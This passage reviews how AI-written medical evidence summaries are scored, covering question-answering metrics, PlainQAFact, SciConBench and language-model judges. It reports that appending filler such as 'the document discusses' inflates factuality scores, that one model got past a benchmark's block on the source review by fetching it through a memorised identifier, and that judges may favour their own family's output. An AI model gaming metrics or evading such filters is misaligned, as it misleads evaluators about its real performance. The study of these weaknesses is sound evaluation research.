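Scoring a claim by its best-matching chunk makes sense for a news article, where one passage usually contains the whole fact. It is much less suitable when trials disagree, because one favourable trial out of ten can give the claim "the drug reduces deaths" a nearly perfect score. A correct statement about all ten trials together may score poorly, because no single chunk entails it. These metrics are therefore better for checking a summary against a finished review than against the trials.

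### Questions and answers

In some question-answering metrics, one model picks a phrase from the summary and writes a question that the phrase answers, and another model answers the question from the source. If that answer matches the phrase, the statement counts as consistent with the source. Other metrics, such as SummaQA, take their questions from the source instead.

These metrics are much better at detecting a wrong name than a wrong verb. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) planted errors in one-sentence news summaries and scored them with several metrics. The original summaries averaged 27.9 on FEQA, which takes its questions from the summary. Three wrong entities (such as the names of people or places) lowered the average to 15.8, but three errors of other kinds lowered it only to 26.1. ROUGE-L, computed against the source article, rose slightly with the number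 of these other errors.

The way the questions are written probably explains the difference. For the false summary "metformin increased blood glucose in women with gestational diabetes", a typical question would be "What did metformin increase in women with gestational diabetes?" If the source says that metformin reduced blood glucose, a model that picks the closest match may still answer "blood glucose". The answers would then match, and the check would not detect the reversed effect.

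Gabriel and colleagues found that taking the questions from the source worked more consistently across types of text, but neither approach did well on real output. They had people label the errors in 500 generated summaries of news and conversations, and the strongest correlation between a question-answering metric and the errors was −0.14, where −1 would be perfect. The models behind these metrics are now very old, so the problem with verbs is a more lasting finding than the numbers.

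### Explanations that are not in the abstract

A plain language summary often has to include information that its source leaves out. You and Guo collected 200 human-written plain language summaries, mainly from Cochrane reviews, and paid annotators with biomedical degrees to compare each of the 2,740 sentences with the scientific abstract. The annotators classed 44% of the sentences as added explanations, such as a description of what a contraceptive patch looks like. About two thirds of these explanations had no related sentence in the abstract. A metric that checks sentences only against the abstract therefore cannot verify about 29% of all the sentences, including many that help a lay reader most.

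PlainQAFact, their metric, handles the two kinds of sentence differently:

1. A classifier labels each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation.
2. Llama 3.1 picks out key phrases, and another model writes questions about them.
3. A third model answers the questions from the abstract. For explanations, it also gets passages retrieved from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
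4. BERTScore compares each answer with the original phrase.

The final score is the average of all sentence scores. If *a* simplifications average *S* and *b* explanations average *E*, the final score is (*aS* + *bE*) / (*a* + *b*). For example, six simplifications averaging 0.90 and four explanations averaging 0.60 give 0.78.

To test the metric, You and Guo had GPT-4o falsify every sentence in the 200 summaries. They measured how often a true summary outscored a false one, using the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance). They ran the same test on FareBio, a set of biomedical paper summaries written by language models, where the errors were the models' own.

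| Metric | Summaries falsified by GPT-4o | FareBio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted to score | 0.992 | 0.757 |
| PlainQAFact | 0.964 | 0.661 |
| QAFactEval (questions and answers) | 0.964 | 0.816 |
| AlignScore | 0.925 | 0.810 |
| SummaC | 0.741 | 0.825 |
| QuestEval (questions and answers) | 0.701 | 0.864 |

The order on FareBio is almost the reverse. You and Guo mostly blame its labels, and show one sentence marked false even though it restates the source. FareBio also has only 33 false summaries, so the figures are imprecise. But the first test was unusually easy, because every sentence in a false summary was wrong. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in detecting errors it had generated.

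The evidence for retrieval is stronger. On summaries containing only sentences the classifier had labelled as explanations, PlainQAFact scored 0.727 with the abstract alone and 0.810 with the textbooks and StatPearls added. The classifier is a weak point because the annotators who labelled its training data often disagreed about what counts as an explanation (kappa 0.43).

PlainQAFact also misses wrong numbers. In one FareBio summary, a range of figures broke off at "0", which made the sentence false. The metric's question was about the word "physicians", not the range. A metric with this fault could easily miss a wrong risk ratio.

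FactPICO, an earlier dataset, contains plain language summaries of single trials, written by language models. According to You and Guo, experts assessed the PICO elements and the reported evidence but labelled factuality only for added information. In a pilot study on these summaries, You and Guo found that existing metrics poorly reflected whether the added information was true.

### Raising a score with empty sentences

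Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, asked whether such metrics detect errors or just respond to surface features. They tested five specialised models (SummaC, AlignScore, QuestEval, UniEval and MiniCheck) and GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted to give a consistency score. Most of the texts were news and conversations, and a small share were clinical.

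They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels of factuality from shallow features such as word overlap. They called summaries "easy" if this network was confidently right about them and "hard" if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries, and SummaC and QuestEval dropped the most. Some of the hard cases may just have wrong human labels, which would lower every metric's results. Even so, the finding is worrying for evidence summaries, because a reversed effect is a typical hard case. The false sentence shares nearly all its words with the source.

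Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and built the fragment "the document discusses" from them. Replacing an entire summary with this fragment raised the average score by more than 0.2 on SummaC, AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck. Adding it to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's real errors did.

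In one example, AlignScore gave a sentence about the release date of the PlayStation 4 a score of 0.33, which rose to 0.76 when the researchers added a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. Averaging explains only part of this increase, since adding a second sentence with a perfect score would raise the average to only 0.67. An evidence summary could get a similar boost by accident if it ends with a stock phrase such as "more research is needed", which fits almost any set of trials.

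These tricks barely changed GPT-4o-mini's scores, and it was the most reliable of the six at telling real corrections from harmless rewording. However, it sometimes relied on knowledge from its training instead of the article it was given. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false claims, each with one summary that matched the altered article and one that was true but contradicted it. It scored the contradictory summary higher 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with unaltered articles. Such errors are rare, but the risk is greatest when a new review overturns what most earlier texts said, which is also when accurate summaries matter most.

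### Source or reference

The choice of trusted text can change whether human or model summaries appear more accurate. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. They used four metrics that split a text into claims and check each one.

The SciNews dataset pairs research papers with summaries for a general audience. With only the paper as evidence, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models' summaries scored between 0.724 and 0.752. When the metrics could also use evidence from the web, the human score rose to about its level on the other datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human writers had added correct background knowledge, which the metrics counted as errors when they had only the paper.

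On the other four datasets, which include EU legal texts and video presentations, the human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the average model even when checked against the source alone. The penalty seems to apply mainly when the task calls for explanation, as plain language summarization does.

A web search for evidence may find the human summary itself, or articles based on it, which would make the summary's claims look well supported whether or not they were true. This could explain some of the recovery on SciNews.

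Checking a summary against an expert review avoids some of these difficulties. The reviewers have already weighed the conflicting trials, so one favourable trial can't justify a claim about all of them. But the score then depends on what the reviewers chose to write.

### Splitting conclusions into facts

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* introduces SciConBench, a benchmark that takes this approach. By October 2026 it had 9,214 questions, each based on the objectives of a Cochrane review. An AI agent searches the web and answers each question in a paragraph, which a program compares with the review.

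The comparison uses atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. GPT-5.1 splits each sentence into these facts. In the steroid review, the statement that treatment reduces perinatal death, neonatal death and respiratory distress syndrome would become three facts. GPT-5.1 also replaces vague references, so that "this treatment" becomes the name of the drug. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, adds missing comparisons and conditions and removes irrelevant facts and repetition. The program skips the relevance check for the reviewers' own conclusions.

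Two doctors checked 469 facts from 200 sentences. They judged 96.4% faithful to the original sentence and 96.0% complete, and found repetition in 9.5% of the sentences. In one error, the program turned a statement that "some studies" of melatonin had noted less harm from chemotherapy into a general association. In another, it kept a possible increase in lymphoma risk but dropped the figures that showed how uncertain the increase was. Splitting sentences into facts can therefore introduce the same errors about certainty that the benchmark is meant to detect.

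### From labels to a score

A language-model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, then labels the facts. It marks each fact from the agent's conclusion as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or not supported. It also marks whether the agent's conclusion supports each fact from the reviewers' conclusions. With *n* facts in the agent's conclusion and *m* in the reviewers', the scores are:

precision = (supported / *n*) × (1 − contradicted / *n*)

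recall = reference facts covered / *m*

As with ROUGE, F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose an agent's conclusion has 10 facts, of which the review supports 6, contradicts 1 and does not cover 3. Precision is the share supported (0.6) times the share not contradicted (0.9), or 0.54. If the conclusion covers 4 of the reviewers' 8 facts, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.52.

The extra factor in precision makes a contradiction lower the score more than an unsupported statement does. If the contradicted fact had been correct, precision would have been 0.70. Leaving it out would have given 6 out of 9, or 0.67, and replacing it with an unsupported fact would have given 0.60. Reversing it gives 0.54. This order makes sense for medicine, where a wrong answer is usually more dangerous than a missing one. But the penalty shrinks as the text gets longer. In a conclusion with 50 facts, one contradiction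 multiplies precision by 0.98.

The labels also account for certainty, unlike PIO-Overlap and Delta-EI. A conclusion covers a reference fact only if it matches the fact's certainty, so "steroids reduce bleeding in the brain" should not get credit for "steroids probably reduce bleeding in the brain". The written guidelines for the doctors who checked the judge were stricter and counted overstatement as a contradiction.

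### How closely the judge matches doctors

Two doctors labelled a sample of facts, and a third settled their disagreements. The work took about six minutes per fact, compared with about two seconds for the judge.

| | Facts in agents' conclusions | Facts in reviewers' conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 129 | 119 |
| Agreement between the two doctors | 69.1% (kappa 0.52) | 83.2% (kappa 0.66) |
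| Average agreement between judge and doctor | 69.5% (kappa 0.51) | 85.4% (kappa 0.70) |
| Judge's accuracy against the final labels | 83.0% | 90.3% |

The judge agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the judge can replace a single doctor for this task, but the labels are still uncertain because the doctors disagreed on nearly a third of the facts from agents' conclusions. In one case from the recall task, they disagreed over whether a text recommending higher doses of therapy after a stroke supported the claim that extra rehabilitation "may provide added benefits".

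The accuracy figures are probably a little high. The researchers tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings for each task, using three models, and reported the best combination's score on the same facts they had used to choose it. For the agents' facts, the best combination had an F1 score of 0.84 at a temperature (the randomness setting) of 0.2. The same model and prompt scored 0.74 at a temperature of 0 and 0.73 at 1. A gap that large between such similar settings is more likely to be luck than a real advantage.

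The judge is also stricter than the doctors about coverage. Excluding the facts used as examples in prompts, 45 of 113 reference facts were covered according to the doctors' final labels. The published precision and recall imply that the judge counted 38. With its reasoning set to high, it would have counted only 26. Recall scores on the benchmark are therefore probably somewhat too low, and the high reasoning setting could have lowered them by a further third.

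The judge is strict partly because of differences in wording. One agent wrote that antibiotics don't meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with acute infections of the nose and sinuses. Both doctors considered this supported by a review of antibiotics for the common cold and similar infections. The judge rejected it because the agent and the review used different terms for the condition and the outcome. Fact checking mostly solves the problem of paraphrase, but an agent can still lose points for using different medical terms from Cochrane.

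To check the whole procedure, the researchers submitted the reviewers' own conclusions for 100 reviews as if an agent had written them. These scored an F1 of 0.95, so the splitting and labelling steps lower the score only slightly when the text is right. Because the program was comparing each text with itself, the result doesn't show how well an expert would do. A second team of reviewers writing conclusions from the same trials would presumably score lower, but nobody has measured by how much.

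### Blocking the original review

An agent with web access can find the Cochrane review and copy its answer. To prevent this, the researchers built a filter that removes search results from Cochrane's websites, results whose titles contain "Cochrane" or the review's title, and anything published after the review. It also blocks any page whose text contains "Cochrane" or the review's title.

The researchers checked 150 search results and pages by hand. The filter had caught every copy of the original reviews, but it missed some indirect sources, such as news coverage, and blocked a few harmless pages. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got past the filter by using a memorised review identifier to fetch the text from another database. The researchers have since fixed this.

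The main test used 268 reviews published after the training data of the original eight systems ended. These are some of the average F1 scores, including two open-weight models that the researchers added later and that may have seen some of the reviews in training:

| System | No web access | Web access | Web access, review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
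| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Web access helped most of these models a lot, but blocking the original review removed nearly all of the gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did barely better with filtered web access than with none. Any test of evidence summaries that lets models find the original review is therefore likely to measure search as much as synthesis.

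Finding the review didn't guarantee a good answer. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, scored only 0.522 even without a filter, and Google's AI Overview scored 0.384.

In September 2026, the researchers tested seven recent models on 185 reviews published since July 2025, with the original reviews blocked. GPT-6.1 Sol had an average F1 of 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The earlier test used different reviews, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress. GPT-6.1 Sol's average precision was 0.440 and its average recall was 0.450. Its average F1 is lower than both because the benchmark calculates F1 for each review before averaging, and precision and recall often differ widely on a single review.

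### What a low score means

Most of the lost precision comes from facts that the judge labels "not supported", and some of these may be true, so a score of 0.411 doesn't mean that 41% of the facts are correct. For o3-deep-research with the review blocked, the judge labelled 45.0% of the facts supported, 48.7% not supported and 6.3% contradicted. Pooling all the facts gives a precision of 0.42, which would rise to 0.65 if half of the unsupported facts were true and counted as supported. The benchmark can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

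A true fact might lack support for two reasons. First, the judge is given only the review's abstract and plain language summary, so it can't find support that appears only in the full text. The doctors had the full text, so the comparison between them and the judge already reflects some of this effect. Second, the fact might not be in the review at all. The agents were told to write a comprehensive conclusion and discuss the strengths and limits of the evidence, and they often wrote far more than the reviewers had. With the review blocked, GPT-5.1's conclusions had 53 facts on average, compared with between 10 and 11 in the reviewers' conclusions.

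Claude Opus 5.5 shows the effect of this on the newer reviews. It had the highest recall of the seven models, 0.481, and the lowest precision, 0.264. A doctor might find its answers more useful than answers with fewer facts, if the additional facts are true.

The contradictions are more serious, but the headline figure for them can also mislead. With the review blocked, 73% of o3-deep-research's conclusions contained at least one contradicted fact. These conclusions averaged 30 facts each. If the judge wrongly labelled 2% of facts as contradicted, independently of one another, it would flag 45% of conclusions of that length that had no contradictions. The share of all facts that are contradicted, 6.3%, is less sensitive to occasional errors by the judge.

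Some contradictions may also be differences in scope. In one of the researchers' examples, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding in the brain had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. The researchers count this as a wrong effect direction, and it is a misleading answer to the review's question. But both statements could be true, because the review covers clot removal in general and the agent described one type of operation.

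Finally, SciConBench, like ROUGE and Delta-EI, gives serious and minor findings the same weight. The researchers acknowledge that their scores don't measure whether an error would change a medical decision. Labels for each trial element, like those in FactPICO, could be used to give important facts more weight. For example, if one of eight reference facts was about deaths and counted three times as much as each of the others, a summary that omitted only that fact would have a recall of 0.70 instead of 0.88. Clinicians would have to set the weights for each question, which would add to the cost.

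## Language models as judges of whole summaries

A language model can read a whole summary and grade it against written criteria, instead of checking it fact by fact. Given the reference about metformin, such a judge should give the true paraphrase a high grade and the false summary with "increased" a very low one, whereas ROUGE scores the false summary higher.

### Setting up a judge

A judge's prompt contains the text to grade and an answer format, usually with a rubric (the grading criteria) and sometimes with a reference summary or the source. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes three ways of asking for a verdict: scoring one text, choosing the better of two, or ranking several. Choosing between two texts is often easier than scoring one, but the number of verdicts grows quickly with the number of systems. Scoring six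 systems on 100 reviews takes 600 verdicts, while comparing every pair of systems in both orders takes 3,000.

The rating scale matters too. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, write that for human raters of medical text, yes-or-no answers keep each decision simple but can turn a small error into a failure, while scales with many levels lead to more disagreement. Some schemes add a point for a right answer and subtract a fraction for a wrong one. A rubric for evidence summaries could similarly penalise a reversed effect more than an omission.

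Researchers can also average the scores of several judges, which reduces the influence of any one model's quirks but does not correct faults that all the judges share.

### The MedMeta rubric

The panel that Ha and colleagues used for the MedMeta benchmark consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B. Each judge wrote a justification along with its score. In paraphrase, the levels are:

| Score | How the generated conclusion compares with the published one |
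|---|---|
| 5 | Equivalent on every criterion |
| 4 | Has the main findings and most of the specifics |
| 3 | Has the main findings but lacks details |
| 2 | Shares some content but misrepresents the central message |
| 1 | Differs substantially |
| 0 | Contradicts it |

The criteria cover the main findings, specific comparisons, caveats, implications, safety and the overall message. A single score combines all of these, and its levels mix completeness with correctness. A summary that gets four findings right and reverses a fifth could reasonably receive a 2 or a 4. A summary that omits a serious side effect could score the same as one that omits a call for more research.

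### Checking the judges against people

Ha and colleagues compared the panel with nine annotators: three pharmacists, two biologists and four people with master's degrees in biohealth. None is listed as a doctor, and each group averaged at most two years of experience. People without clinical training can often tell whether two conclusions match, but a doctor can better judge which differences could affect a patient.

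The annotators practised on examples that already had scores, then used the same rubric as the judges. They rated conclusions that two models, Gemma and its medical version MedGemma, each wrote for 20 meta-analyses, with and without the studies' abstracts. Three people scored each conclusion.

| Model and input | Correlation | Average difference (people minus judges) | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
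| MedGemma, with abstracts | 0.74 | +0.14 | −1.18 to 1.46 |
| Gemma, with abstracts | 0.65 | +0.31 | −1.42 to 2.04 |
| MedGemma, without abstracts | 0.81 | +0.27 | −1.08 to 1.62 |
| Gemma, without abstracts | 0.70 | +0.10 | −1.58 to 1.78 |

These correlations are far higher than the near-zero ones for ROUGE and BERTScore on single Cochrane summaries, although the systems and ratings were different. They are also imprecise, because each row covers only 20 meta-analyses. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.29 to 0.85 for the lowest correlation and 0.57 to 0.92 for the highest.

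A high correlation doesn't mean that the scores themselves agree. A judge that always gave exactly one point less than people would have a perfect correlation of 1. Ha and colleagues therefore also used Bland-Altman analysis, a standard way to compare two measuring methods in medicine. It takes the difference between the two scores for each summary and calculates:

limits of agreement = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

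About 95% of differences should fall between these limits. For MedGemma with abstracts, the average difference is 0.14 and the standard deviation is about 0.67, so the limits are roughly −1.2 and +1.5. If the panel gives a summary 3 points, people would probably give it between 1.8 and 4.5. On the rubric, that range runs from misrepresenting the central message to including the main findings and most of the specifics. These are the narrowest limits of the four. For Gemma with abstracts, a panel score of 3 could correspond to a human score anywhere from 1.6 to 5.

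Some of this spread comes from noise in the human scores, but a hospital still couldn't rely on the panel to decide whether a particular summary is good enough to show a doctor. The panel could catch some gross failures, since negating the evidence lowered the strongest model's scores by more than two points on average.

### Why averages are more reliable

If the errors on different summaries are independent, averaging over the benchmark's 81 meta-analyses divides the standard deviation of the error by nine, from 0.67 to about 0.07. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, but a bias that affects two systems equally doesn't change the difference between their scores.

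The published figures allow a direct check of this. Combining the gaps in the human scores with the average differences in the table gives the judges' gaps on the same 20 meta-analyses:

| Comparison | Gap according to people | Gap according to judges |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma with abstracts over MedGemma without | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Gemma with abstracts over Gemma without | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| MedGemma over Gemma, both with abstracts | 0.15 | 0.32 |
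| MedGemma over Gemma, both without abstracts | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The judges picked the same winner as people every time and were off by at most 0.21 points. They are accurate enough to show that access to the abstracts helps, but not to rank most of the models in the benchmark, because six of the seven had average scores within 0.24 points of one another when given the correct abstracts. Gemini Flash 2.5 has a more convincing lead.

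But Gemini's lead also raises the possibility that judges favour their own output. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) lists this self-preference among the known faults of language-model judges but gives no figure for it. In MedMeta, o4-mini was both a judge and a contestant, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a smaller Gemini model, and Qwen3 235B judged three small Qwen models. The human check covered only Gemma and MedGemma, which come from Google, as Gemini does. People scored these two slightly higher than the panel did, so there is no sign that the panel favoured them, but the check can't show whether it favoured the other contestants. A simple test would be to recalculate each model's average without the judge from its own family.

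### The same pair in a different order

A language model comparing two summaries may choose one because it comes first. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this with GPT-4.1 in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, using summaries of news stories and research papers. They ran eight comparisons between systems, each on 100 examples, with the summaries shown in both orders. Every system got more votes when its summaries came first, by 3 to 18 votes out of 100, but the order never changed which system won.

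This is reassuring for ranking systems that differ a lot, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 picked the right winners. Li and colleagues used a judge because extensive human rating would have been too much work. In one comparison on research papers, GPT-4.1 preferred a basic model to a version trained on reference summaries in 71 or 89 of the 100 examples, depending on the order of the two summaries. The trained version scored much higher on ROUGE, at 17.7 against 11.2 on a 100-point scale. Without human ratings, we can't tell which result is more misleading.

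Chen and colleagues' benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes human ratings of full systematic reviews written by AI systems. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared 90 pairs of reviews and chose the one in each pair with more insight, meaning analytical depth and key findings. A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts, counting both orders of each pair, that match the students' combined preference.

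| Judge | Pairs with contradictory verdicts after a swap | Accuracy, basic prompt | Accuracy, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 21% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 38% | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Max | 39% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
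| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Average accuracy across all the prompts that Chen and colleagues tried was 0.498, about the same as chance. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs when the two summaries were swapped. Averaging the results from both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it can't reveal a preference if the model doesn't consistently favor either summary. It would be better to keep only the verdicts that are the same in both orders and send the other pairs to a person, although GPT-5.2 would then settle only 44% of the pairs.

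This was a hard test, and it differs from grading an evidence summary. The reports averaged nearly 4,800 tokens, far more than a typical Cochrane conclusion. All the systems in these comparisons used GPT-5, and some pairs differed only in how the system had searched for studies, so the students may have seen little difference between the reports. The students also weren't asked which report got the effect of a treatment right. The results are a good reason to distrust language models as judges of insight, but they don't show much about whether the models can detect a reversed finding.

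### How the prompt changes the verdict

Adding a rubric lowered accuracy on the systematic-review reports for all eight judges, though only very slightly for GPT-4o-mini. On one set of general research reports, however, it raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71.

Prompts can matter even more for a single model. When GPT-5.2 ranked scientific surveys by their structure, its accuracy was 0.42 with the basic prompt, 0.72 with a rubric, and 0.15 with both a rubric and a reference. Some of the drop to 0.15 may come from prompts that were too long for the model to process, because Chen and colleagues count those cases as wrong verdicts.

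References helped most when there was a definite answer to check. When judges had to decide whether a model's final answer was correct, giving them the right answer raised their average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.82. This probably explains much of the difference between MedMeta and the systematic-review reports. The MedMeta judges compared a short conclusion with an expert one, while the LongJudgeBench judges had to decide which of two long reports was more insightful.

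Other results fit this explanation. Language models did well at narrow tasks such as checking single facts or rating readability, but poorly at predicting which summary a particular reader would prefer.

Judges can also give high scores to text that merely looks thorough. In one case from LongJudgeBench, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. An evidence summary could get undeserved credit in the same way by describing every trial in detail and barely mentioning the pooled result.

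A judge that sees the source may also favor summaries that copy from it. Li and colleagues found that the entailment metric SummaC sometimes scored expert summaries lower than generated ones, because some generated summaries closely followed the first paragraph of a source. They did not test GPT-4.1 for this fault, but a language-model judge could easily have it if it checks only whether the source supports each sentence. The rubric should therefore also cover whether the summary combines the studies.

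### How many human labels a judge needs

Because a judge's accuracy varies so much with the task and the prompt, a team should check it on its own summaries before using it. The number of labels this takes depends on how precise the answer has to be. If a judge has a correlation of 0.70 with human scores on a random sample, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are:

| Summaries with human labels | Confidence interval |
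|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.64 to 0.75 |

A team that requires a correlation of at least 0.60 still couldn't be sure after 100 labels. Metric Match, the method that Unell and colleagues propose, tries to get a better estimate from fewer labels by choosing which summaries people should rate:

1. The judge and several other language models score every summary.
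2. A program calculates the correlation between the judge and each of the other models, then averages the results.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size the team can afford to label and repeats the calculation on each.
4. It keeps the subset whose average is closest to the one for the full collection.
5. People label that subset, and the correlation between their scores and the judge's is the estimate.

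For example, if the judge's average correlation with the other models is 0.62 on all the summaries, the program searches for a subset where it is also close to 0.62. The method assumes that the judge's agreement with people on this subset will also be typical. This assumption can fail, since models may agree with one another for reasons unrelated to human opinion. The final estimate still depends on the human labels, so a fault shared by all the models can make the subset less representative, but the estimate will still reflect any disagreement between the judge and people on the labelled summaries.

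Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match on four collections with existing human ratings, including evidence summaries from the MSLR data. They used 75 combinations of five judges and 15 sets of ratings. Compared with random selection, Metric Match reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. These two figures are consistent. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an 18.7% reduction in error corresponds to about 34% fewer labels (1 − 0.813² = 0.34).

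The benefit for any one team is less certain. When Unell and colleagues averaged the error over 40 trials, Metric Match did better than random selection in 84% of comparisons. But a team normally collects its labels only once, and in a single trial Metric Match came closer to the truth only 54% of the time. The advantage was largest with 5 labels and had mostly disappeared by 50. Their example saving of $1,041.67 assumes that a team needs 25 labels instead of 50, and that each label takes five minutes of a specialist doctor's time at $500 an hour.

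The method also doesn't establish how high the correlation must be. Unell and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, but the right one depends on how the team will use the scores. Approving summaries one at a time requires a much more reliable judge than ranking two very different systems.

### What two experts found in syntheses of 102 articles

Human labels are an uncertain standard even when the raters know the subject well. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools all 102 articles from a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which text, rated every theme from 1 to 5 on writing quality, depth, veracity, insight and usefulness. These are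 the average scores:

| Tool | Expert A: veracity | Expert A: insight | Expert A: all criteria | Expert B: veracity | Expert B: insight | Expert B: all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |

Both experts rated every tool higher for veracity than for insight. The prompt may partly explain this, because it included strict rules against unsupported claims but no request for interpretation. Each tool also ran only once.

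The experts gave the same rating only 24% of the time and were within one point of each other 67% of the time. Expert A, who had led the published review, gave scores 0.94 points higher on average and clearly preferred Claude Code, while Expert B put Codex slightly ahead. A language-model judge tuned to match Expert A would rank the tools differently from one tuned to match Expert B. Averaging several experts' ratings would help, as would asking about specific errors instead of overall quality.

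The experts' written comments were more useful than their scores. All three tools overstated the agreement among studies, and one described an "absolute consensus" even though the prompt prohibited claims of consensus without evidence. NotebookLM quoted a referee's comment on the manuscript as if it came from the article. One synthesis described a warm conveyor belt, a current of warm air, as bringing cooler air.

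Another synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, but it was originally defined as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so a judge checking the statement against them would have found support for it.
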